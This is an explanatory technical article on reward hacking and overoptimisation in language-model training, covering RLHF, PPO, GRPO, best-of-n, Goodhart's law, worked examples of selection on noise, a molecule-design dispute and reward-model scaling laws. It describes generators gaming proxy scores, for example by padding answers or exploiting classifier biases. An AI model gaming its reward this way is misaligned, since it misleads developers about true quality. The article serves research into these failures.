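# Reward hacking and overfitting when reinforcement learning optimises another model's score

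## What it means to train one model on another model's score

Developers often improve a generative model, the generator, by training it on scores from an evaluator, which can be a second model or an ordinary program. The evaluator's score, or proxy score, stands in for true quality, which is harder to measure. True quality might mean whether people will approve of an answer to a question, or whether a trading strategy will make money next year. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score by exploiting the evaluator's flaws, without a matching gain in true quality.

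The best-known use of the technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped to turn raw text predictors into chat assistants. Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model that can follow questions, train a preference model on preferences collected from people, and then optimise the language model against the preference model's ratings.

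Optimisation repeats the same steps for each batch of prompts. The generator produces an output for each prompt, the evaluator gives the prompt and output a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), ran one such loop for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, or more than five million graded outputs. The evaluator usually stays fixed during training, so a flaw that the generator can exploit to raise its score at step 50 is still there at step 5,000.

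### The objective, written twice

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an output and $\pi$ for the generator, which assigns each output a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. Training searches for the generator that maximises the average proxy score $\hat r$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]$$

The developer wants the generator that maximises average true quality $u$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[u(x,y)\big]$$

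Let $e(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-u(x,y)$ be the amount by which the evaluator overrates an output. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[e].$$

Training can raise the left-hand side by making outputs better or by making them more overrated, and nothing inside the training loop distinguishes the two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the same difference with the sign reversed.

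Errors in an evaluator's scores do harm when they vary between outputs, whereas an error that is equal for every output is harmless because it raises all scores together. The average error on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how much harm training will do. Suppose that 99 in 100 of a generator's outputs have true quality 5 and score 5, while the other 1 in 100 has true quality 3 and scores 7. The average error before training is 0.04, so the evaluator looks nearly perfect. After fully successful training, the generator produces only the outputs that score 7. The average proxy score rises from 5.02 to 7, while average true quality falls from 4.98 to 3.

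The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that a reward model that predicts well on the outputs people compared may predict poorly on the outputs that optimisation leads to. For example, while DeepSeek trained its model against a reward for helpfulness, the reward rose but the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training. Overoptimisation is the phase in which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls.

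### Gradient training and best-of-n

Developers can apply pressure towards high scores in two ways. The first, policy-gradient reinforcement learning, changes the generator itself. It samples outputs, computes an advantage $A$ for each (the score minus the expected score for that prompt), and moves the parameters $\theta$ along the average of $A\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

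*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the variant known as PPO, which tracks the ratio between an action's new and old probability. For a language model, an action is usually one token of text. PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2, a method called clipping. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1, clipping averaged 0.82, while the same objective with no restraint averaged −0.39. The band limits each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change in the model.

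PPO usually needs a separate value model to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), doesn't. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and sets each output's advantage to its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because of that division, a group whose scores differ by hundredths of a point changes the parameters about as much as a group whose scores differ by whole points. Small errors in the evaluator can therefore determine the direction of training when the outputs are nearly equal.

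In best-of-n, the generator draws $n$ outputs for a prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The generator's parameters do not change, so the method needs no training, and it works with almost any model. But as Liu and colleagues observe, a larger $n$ also makes it easier to find an output that exploits the evaluator. A researcher who tests $n$ trading strategies and reports the one with the best simulated record is also doing best-of-n, with $n$ as the number of trials.

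To compare the pressure that different methods apply, researchers measure how far the generator's outputs have moved from where they started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised generator $\pi$ and the starting one $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, taken over the outputs the optimised generator now produces. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. An unchanged generator has a divergence of zero. If the generator now produces only outputs that used to make up a tenth of its probability, in their old proportions, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

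For best-of-n, much of the literature gave the divergence as exactly $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that $n$ draws rarely repeat one, as with long texts. Otherwise it can be far too high. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

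The bound comes to 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. Moving 20 nats this way would take more than a billion draws per prompt. Gradient training has no such limit, which is one reason it can go further wrong.

### Reward models, judges and backtests

A reward model is a network fitted to comparisons. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick one, and the Bradley–Terry formula links their choices to scores:

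$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning the comparison, a one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Engineers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. The basic formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, but Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

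A judge is a general language model prompted to grade outputs, perhaps against a list of criteria. It needs no further training and costs far less than human labour, but its biases affect the score. DeepSeek used its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 as a judge to compare pairs of answers, then trained a reward model on 66,000 of those pairs. To counter position and length biases, the engineers queried the judge four times on each pair with the answers in random order, and kept preferred and rejected answers comparable in length.

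The evaluator in quantitative finance is often a backtest, a fixed program that runs a trading strategy over a fixed stretch of past market data and works out how it would have performed. The score is commonly the Sharpe ratio,

$$S=\frac{\text{average excess return}}{\text{standard deviation of returns}},$$

where excess return is whatever the strategy earned above a riskless investment. A strategy that beats the riskless rate by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. There is no learned model of taste here, and the arithmetic can be perfectly correct. What can fail is the step from the past to the future, along with whatever the program assumes about costs and prices.

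The training loop treats these evaluators the same way, although they look different. Wang and colleagues describe reward models, AI judges and automatic checkers of mathematics or code as one function that maps a prompt and an output to a number, and a backtest also fits that description. The differences between evaluators matter for understanding how the score goes wrong.

### Three sources of false gain

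Random error is the simplest kind. Suppose sixteen essays are equally good, and a judge's grade for any of them varies by up to a point from one run to the next. The top grade will probably be well above the average, and grading that essay again will tend to bring its grade back down. Random error is harder to see in other evaluators. A trained reward model ordinarily returns the same score every time, because its random error comes from the particular comparisons it was trained on and is fixed after training. A backtest has the same property, since rerunning it on the same ten years of data repeats the same luck. The error shows up only when the reward model is checked against new comparisons, or the backtest is run on different years.

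Systematic errors in a reward model do not disappear with more data of the same kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers may tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a trading backtest that fills every order at the last quoted price, with no fees, overstates the returns of strategies that trade constantly.

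Leaked information can make a score misleading even when the evaluator's arithmetic and standards are sound. For example, a backtest might let a trading strategy use a day's closing price to decide what to buy at that morning's opening price. Nobody could earn the simulated profit in real trading. This error is called look-ahead. The equivalent in language models is a test question that appears in the training data. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from its potential pretraining data because they shared ten-unit runs of text with evaluation questions or solutions, but acknowledged that the filter cannot catch paraphrases.

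"Overfitting" and "reward hacking" each describe part of this problem. Overfitting means tuning something to the chance features of one sample, so that it does worse on a new sample from the same source. A strategy that profits from the luck of one decade is overfitted to that decade. This is also reward hacking, because the generator has raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

The standard test for overfitting, which checks scores on new prompts, can miss reward hacking. If a reward model favours padded answers, a generator that learns to pad will score well on new prompts too, as long as the same reward model scores them. Detecting the padding requires a separate measure of true quality. Overfitting can also occur without a generator, when a reward model memorises its training comparisons. Reward hacking doesn't require intent, since a blind search that keeps the highest-scoring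 of a thousand random strategies can do it.

### Goodhart's law and formal definitions

The general principle is older than any of these systems. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody leans on it as a means of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

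- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) offers the basketball coach who drafts players on height alone.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, like a wind gauge beyond the speeds it was built for.
- Causal: intervening on the proxy breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them.
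- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims works on the metric, as in the story of the colonial bounty on cobras that led people to breed them.

Random error in an evaluator produces the regressional kind, and quirks can produce the extremal or the causal kind. Leaked information has no obvious place in the scheme. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution in *EvalSafetyGap* that a symptom such as a rising score with falling quality does not by itself identify the mechanism. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation does not help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal.

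Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy and true reward of a policy $\pi$ (a generator, in the language of reinforcement learning). The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

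"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner prefers the two. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers.

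When all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, though training may not lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hackability relative to a base policy, such as the generator before optimisation. The proxy must correlate with true reward under that base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition is also narrower than everyday usage, because it excludes a generator whose true quality improved by only half as much as its score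 indicates.

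## How optimisation finds an evaluator's errors

Optimisation finds an evaluator's errors in two ways. First, picking the highest-scoring of many outputs favours those with positive errors, even when all the errors are random. In the simplest case, random errors only make the score too high. Second, training moves the generator towards kinds of output that the evaluator's data hardly covered, where the errors tend to be in the same direction. This shift can make the outputs themselves worse.

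### Selecting on noise

Suppose true quality $X$ is normally distributed across outputs with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_X^2$. The evaluator gives the score $S=X+Z$, where the error $Z$ is independent of $X$ and normally distributed with mean zero and variance $\sigma_Z^2$. A developer sees that an output scored $s$ and wants to know its expected quality.

Let $\lambda=\sigma_X^2/(\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2)$ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Write quality as a part that follows the score plus a remainder $R$:

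$$X-\mu=\lambda(S-\mu)+R,\qquad R=(1-\lambda)(X-\mu)-\lambda Z.$$

The remainder has mean zero. Its covariance with the score is $(1-\lambda)\sigma_X^2-\lambda\sigma_Z^2$, which equals zero for this choice of $\lambda$. Because $R$ and $S$ are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so knowing the score does not change the expected remainder. That leaves the shrinkage formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=s]=\mu+\lambda(s-\mu).$$

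The best estimate of an output's quality is the average score plus a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the output's score and that average. $\lambda$ is smaller when scores are noisier. If quality and error have equal variance, $\lambda$ is one half, so an essay that scores 9 where the average is 5 has an expected quality of 7. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies this formula to reward models and proves that it holds approximately for errors that are not normally distributed but stay within narrow bounds.

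The size of the inflation depends on how extreme the winning score is. Let $m_n$ be the expected value of $M$, the largest of $n$ independent draws $G_1,\dots,G_n$ from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). For any $t>0$,

$$e^{t\,m_n}\le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big]\le \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tG_i}\big]=n\,e^{t^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest member. Taking logarithms gives $m_n\le (\ln n)/t+t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so

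$$m_n\le\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

The square root describes the growth well but is too high at any practical $n$. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against using it as an approximation "unless n is fantastically large". They propose instead the level that a single draw exceeds with probability $0.56/n$. For 100 draws, the square root gives 3.03 and their substitute gives 2.54. The actual expected maximum is 2.51. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, this is half the expected distance between the largest and smallest draws, which Cook (2026) calculates as 5.015 in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*.

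Now suppose quality and error both have mean 0 and variance 1, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 outputs. The scores have variance 2, so the expected score of the chosen output is $\sqrt2\times2.51$, or about 3.55. By the shrinkage formula, its expected true quality is half of that, about 1.77, and the other half is error. Choosing by true quality would have given an expected quality of 2.51.

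| Outputs drawn | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ | Best true quality available | Winner's score, choosing on the noisy score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 5.44 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.86 | 6.87 | 3.44 |

In general the winner's expected quality is $\mu+\rho\,\sigma_X m_n$, where $\rho=\sqrt\lambda$ is the correlation between score and quality. In the example $\rho$ is 0.71, so choosing by the noisy score gives, on average, 71% of the gain from choosing by true quality. Making up the rest takes many more draws, because the maximum grows so slowly. It takes about 3,000 draws ranked by the noisy score to match 100 ranked by true quality.

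*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of projects and managers pick the one with the highest estimate. The chosen project falls short of its estimate on average, even if no single estimate is biased, because choosing the highest estimate favours those that came out too high. In finance, the deflated Sharpe ratio corrects a backtest for this inflation.

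Selection on noise of this kind wastes effort and produces false confidence, but it does not make the outputs worse. The slope $\lambda$ is positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality, and every row of the table has a better winner than the row above it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* draws the same conclusion from the formula. In its experiments, however, the measure of true quality rose and later fell, and independent normal noise cannot produce that fall.

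### When noise does cause a fall

The shrinkage formula assumes that errors have the same spread for every output. Suppose instead that half of a generator's outputs are plain answers with a true quality of 1, which the evaluator always scores correctly. The other half are obscure answers with a true quality of 0, and the evaluator's scores for them have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Neither group is overrated on average.

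A single random output has an expected quality of 0.5. With best-of-3 this rises to 0.71, because a plain answer usually gets the highest score. But each obscure answer has a 16% chance of scoring above 1, and with enough draws one of them almost certainly will. Expected quality drops to 0.44 with best-of-10 and to less than 0.001 with best-of-100, because heavy selection favours the outputs whose scores are least reliable. Errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution can cause a similar collapse even when their spread is the same for every output.

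Knowing that a score is imperfect is therefore not enough to predict how true quality will change as optimisation gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of selection at the time of use, which found that as selection gets stronger, true quality could improve throughout, improve and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on how the score's errors relate to the outputs that optimisation favours.

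### How training reaches unfamiliar outputs

A learned evaluator is usually more accurate on some kinds of output than others, because it is trained on whatever outputs were collected and has to extrapolate to the rest. Its extrapolation errors are often systematic, because it extends one pattern to a whole region of outputs.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The starting generator produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is a weighted average of true acceptability (60%) and a spurious feature (40%), and the third output has so much of the spurious feature that it scores highest. The score still correlates positively with true acceptability over the starting generator's outputs because the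 third output is so rare.

In this example, training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its score and a smaller $\tau$ means stronger optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The worst output starts out 24.5 times less likely than the best one. The two become equally likely when the gap between their scores, divided by $\tau$, reaches $\ln 24.5$, or about 3.2. As $\tau$ shrinks further, average acceptability, which started at 0.74, approaches 0.4. Best-of-n also moves the average towards 0.4, but without any training, because the worst output has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws and is selected whenever it appears.

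Sampling can find that flaw because 2% is not very rare. Gradient training can also reach outputs that no feasible number of samples from the starting generator would contain, by reinforcing features that many outputs share. If the evaluator overrates every answer that is a little longer, the resulting updates to the generator's parameters add up across prompts. When it overrates just one odd answer to one prompt, the update is largely unrelated to those from other prompts, and such updates largely cancel.

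In a simple model of this, the lengths of the starting generator's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. The evaluator's score rises steadily with length. Each update multiplies the probability of an answer by $e^{0.1z}$, where $z$ is its length measured in standard deviations, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Because the distribution is normal, this leaves the spread unchanged and raises the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, or 5 words. After 80 updates, the average answer has 600 words.

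The starting generator would produce an answer that long less than once in a thousand trillion attempts. The longest of 500 draws from it would average about 350 words, and the longest of a million about 440. But no update in the training run depended on a rare event, because at every stage about one answer in 44 was at least 100 words longer than the current average. Each batch therefore contained longer answers to reinforce, which raised the average for the next batch.

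In this model, the KL divergence from the starting generator after $t$ updates is $(0.1t)^2/2$ nats. After 80 updates it is 32 nats, far more than best-of-n can practically reach. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that in practice, too, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps when it was not penalised. According to the paper, this is because each training step modifies the result of the previous one, while best-of-n searches close to the starting generator.

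Whether this movement does harm depends on whether the score still matches true quality in the new region. Suppose the evaluator learned from comparisons between answers of 100 to 300 words, in which people preferred the longer ones, but people lose patience beyond 300 words. True quality then improves for roughly the first 20 updates and declines for the other 60. The score rises throughout because hardly any of the evaluator's data came from answers long enough to show the reversal.

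*Better Call Reward* (2026) recorded a similar run, in which a language model trained on legal reasoning against a proxy that depended heavily on length. Over about 15,000 scored outputs, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the maximum length allowed. Nearly all of the apparent progress was therefore false, but the model did not get measurably worse.

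This can also happen when the evaluator is not a learned model. *Correlated Proxies* examined traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation as well as language model training. In the traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of a larger number of human drivers. The proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short total commute, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. In all four settings, the correlation between proxy and true reward broke down when reinforcement learning optimised the proxy, and the true reward ended lower than it started.

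Processes other than gradient training also find systematic flaws, and a flaw that is easy to reach takes only one step to find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a search over prompts, reported by Wahi (2026), in which one altered prompt raised a measure of "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt did this by imitating wording, and the system became no more precise at its job of identifying defects.

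### Why average accuracy is not enough

Results from optimisation theory show that making an evaluator more accurate in the usual sense can be no help when its score is being optimised. Under the standard guarantee in learning theory, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a model trained on enough examples will very probably be close to the truth on most inputs from the same source. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of proofs that this guarantee does not carry over to finding the best input.

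One proof concerns maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. An algorithm that can look up the value of any selection can always achieve at least 63% of the best possible coverage by repeatedly adding the set that covers the most new items. Random examples of selections and their values are also enough to learn a good approximation to the value of nearly every selection. But an algorithm that has only these examples, even if their number grows polynomially with the problem size $n$, cannot guarantee more than about $2^{-c\sqrt n}$ of the best possible coverage, for some constant $c$, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

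This happens because the best selections depend on details that random examples almost never reveal. A model can get those details wrong and still predict nearly every example correctly. Similar proofs exist for minimising convex functions, which are normally among the easiest to optimise.

Qian and colleagues propose instead that the model be accurate at the points the optimiser visits. They prove that this is sufficient for several standard algorithms, including the step-by-step method for problems like maximum coverage. This requirement is easier to meet than accuracy everywhere, but it is hard to check in advance for a generator in training, because the evaluator's errors help determine which points the generator visits. A developer can collect data along the generator's path only after training has begun to produce it.

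### The dispute over molecule design

Drug research is a good setting for testing these ideas. A generator proposes molecules, and a classifier trained on laboratory results predicts whether each one will act on a chosen protein. Testing the proposals in a laboratory is slow and expensive, but training extra classifiers costs little, and a gap between their scores reveals errors that only one classifier makes.

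Renz and colleagues (2019) used this in a controlled experiment. They took three public datasets, each about activity on one protein, and randomly split each into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules. They trained one classifier on the first half, and the generators would try to raise its score. They trained a second on the same half with a different random seed, and a third on the other half. All three were random forests, collections of decision trees whose score is the share of trees that vote "active". Chemists would ordinarily treat three such models as interchangeable.

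Three generators then optimised molecules against the first classifier. One was a neural network that writes molecules as strings of characters, another was a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines molecular structures, and the third was a swarm search through a numerical representation of molecules. The first classifier's score rose, but the scores from the other two classifiers lagged behind it, ended lower on average, and in some runs fell while the first was still rising.

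Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases of the classifier. If a molecule scores well with the first forest but poorly with the second, which differs only in its random seed, the high score must come from chance in how the first forest was trained. If it scores poorly only with the third forest, the high score comes from chance patterns in the training data. They also noticed that the generated molecules resembled the first half of the data more than the second, as one would expect if the generators had picked up peculiarities of that half. They proposed stopping optimisation once the control scores stop rising. Training the control requires setting aside a good part of a small dataset, which weakens the classifier that guides the search.

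A team that included researchers from the drug company Sanofi challenged this interpretation in 2022. Renz and colleagues had assumed that if one classifier scored an ordinary molecule highly, the others would too. The Sanofi team tested this assumption on molecules that no generator had optimised. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before any training, then added close chemical relatives of those molecules to get a smoother estimate.

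Before any optimisation, the first classifier already disagreed with the third, which was trained on other data. The gap between their scores widened as the first classifier's score rose, reaching about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the top molecules. The gap between the two classifiers trained on the same data did not widen this way, which suggests that the choice of data mattered more than the random seed. In the dataset for EGFR, a protein that cancer drugs target, the first classifier gave its top molecules scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the third gave them less than 0.2. A generator that proposed only ordinary molecules and chose the ones with the highest scores would have shown a large gap too. In two of the datasets, the high-scoring molecules also resembled the first half of the data before any optimisation.

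The shrinkage formula applies here, with a second classifier as the check. The datasets were small, at 842, 667 and 842 molecules, with between 40 and 140 active ones each, so a high score from any one forest owed much to luck. To test whether such luck could explain the whole gap between the two classifiers' scores, the Sanofi team used the set-aside molecules to estimate the range of control scores to expect at each level of the first score. The control scores during optimisation never fell below that range.

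That test was lenient because the range had to contain 95% of individual scores, while the curves from the optimisation runs were averages over many molecules, which vary much less. A real effect of drift could have stayed within the range. The Sanofi team concluded that the classifiers, not the generators, caused the behaviour that Renz and colleagues had seen, but acknowledged that generators might still be exploiting biases.

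In its second experiment, the team prepared two tasks in which the classifiers agreed on ordinary molecules from the start. The first task used a different dataset, with closely matched molecules in its two halves. The second kept one of the original datasets, but the team made the forests less sensitive to individual examples by using 200 trees instead of 100 and requiring at least three molecules at each final branch instead of one. The same three generators now raised all the scores together, with no major gap. But the team had also changed the generators' starting point from a random sample of a large chemical database to molecules like those the classifiers had learned from. For the task that reused an original dataset, the improvement could therefore have come from the better forests, the more familiar starting point, or both.

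The two interpretations suggest different remedies. If the search is at fault, developers should limit how far it goes, or stop it when an independent control score stops improving. If the classifier is at fault, those measures leave the cause in place, and developers should get more data, choose a smoother model, and compare several classifiers on held-out examples before optimising. That comparison takes little work and indicates how much of a later gap to expect from selection alone. Neither group's evidence rules out the other's explanation, and the Sanofi team's own advice to start the generator near the classifier's training data implies that distance from that data matters.

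Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, measured how far optimised molecules moved from the training data. They designed molecules to inhibit EGFR and to score well on predicted stability and ability to cross membranes, two properties that affect how a drug behaves in the body. With no restriction, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules differed greatly from anything in the training data and did not resemble known EGFR inhibitors.

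In the restricted version, a molecule earned no reward unless it was similar enough to at least one training example for each of the three predictors. Similarity ran from 0 to 1, and an automatic search set the minimums at 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. The predictions still improved under these limits. Many of the resulting molecules contained a structure typical of real EGFR inhibitors, and the designs included an approved drug. However, a search that must stay near known molecules cannot find good ones far from them. Another approach leaves the search unrestricted and trains the evaluator to give deliberately low scores to unfamiliar inputs.

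Agreement between classifiers is also weaker evidence than it appears. All three forests in the original experiment used the same method, the same description of molecules and the same kind of laboratory data, so a flaw in any of these would raise all their scores together. For example, even in the tasks where the scores agreed, the Sanofi team's generators produced some molecules that no chemist would consider plausible drugs, with long chains of sulphur atoms or the same nitrogen-rich ring repeated several times.

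Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, report that scores from a widely used docking program rise with the size of the molecule, so a generator can improve them by adding atoms. Running the program again with another random seed would not remove this flaw, because all runs share it. Liu and Liu recommend comparing molecules of similar size and including random molecules as a baseline. They also note that most studies of molecule generators report only computed scores, with no laboratory tests.

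## What happens to true quality when a learned reward model is optimised

One way to test whether optimising a reward model improves a language model's outputs is to ask people to judge them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early test of this kind. The researchers trained several summarisation models against one reward model, optimising some much more heavily than others, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

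Finding exactly where the peak is, and what moves it, takes a very large number of comparisons, and human comparisons are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a model in place of the human. Later researchers have reused their experimental design.

### A model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as true quality. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, this "gold" model always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The comparisons recorded only which answer was preferred, like the human choices used to train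 an ordinary reward model.

The team then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. They set the starting generator's average gold score to 0 and used the standard deviation of gold scores as the unit. The reinforcement learning runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting generator, except in one set of experiments.

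One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

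### The two fitted laws

Let $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator. For best-of-n, the researchers computed the divergence from the formula $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. They found that the gold score $R$ followed a different law for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and can depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast optimisation improves the answers at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors later lower the gold score.

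The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta$, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

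The laws also give the point at which true quality falls back to its starting level. For best-of-n, this happens at twice the distance at which quality peaks, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it happens at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.24$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n then peaks at $d=2$, or 4 nats, with a gold score of 1. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{1.5}\approx4.5$, or about 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.08.

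| KL divergence (nats) | Draws needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.07 |
| 100 | out of reach | – | 0.47 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), then tested it with a new experiment up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The law predicted the new part of the curve well. They also checked whether the reinforcement learning law, fitted to the early part of each run, predicted the later part. This was a weaker test, because they had already seen the later data when they chose the law. The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably fails near the start of training. Alternatives without this defect either predicted results at larger distances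 less well or needed an extra coefficient.

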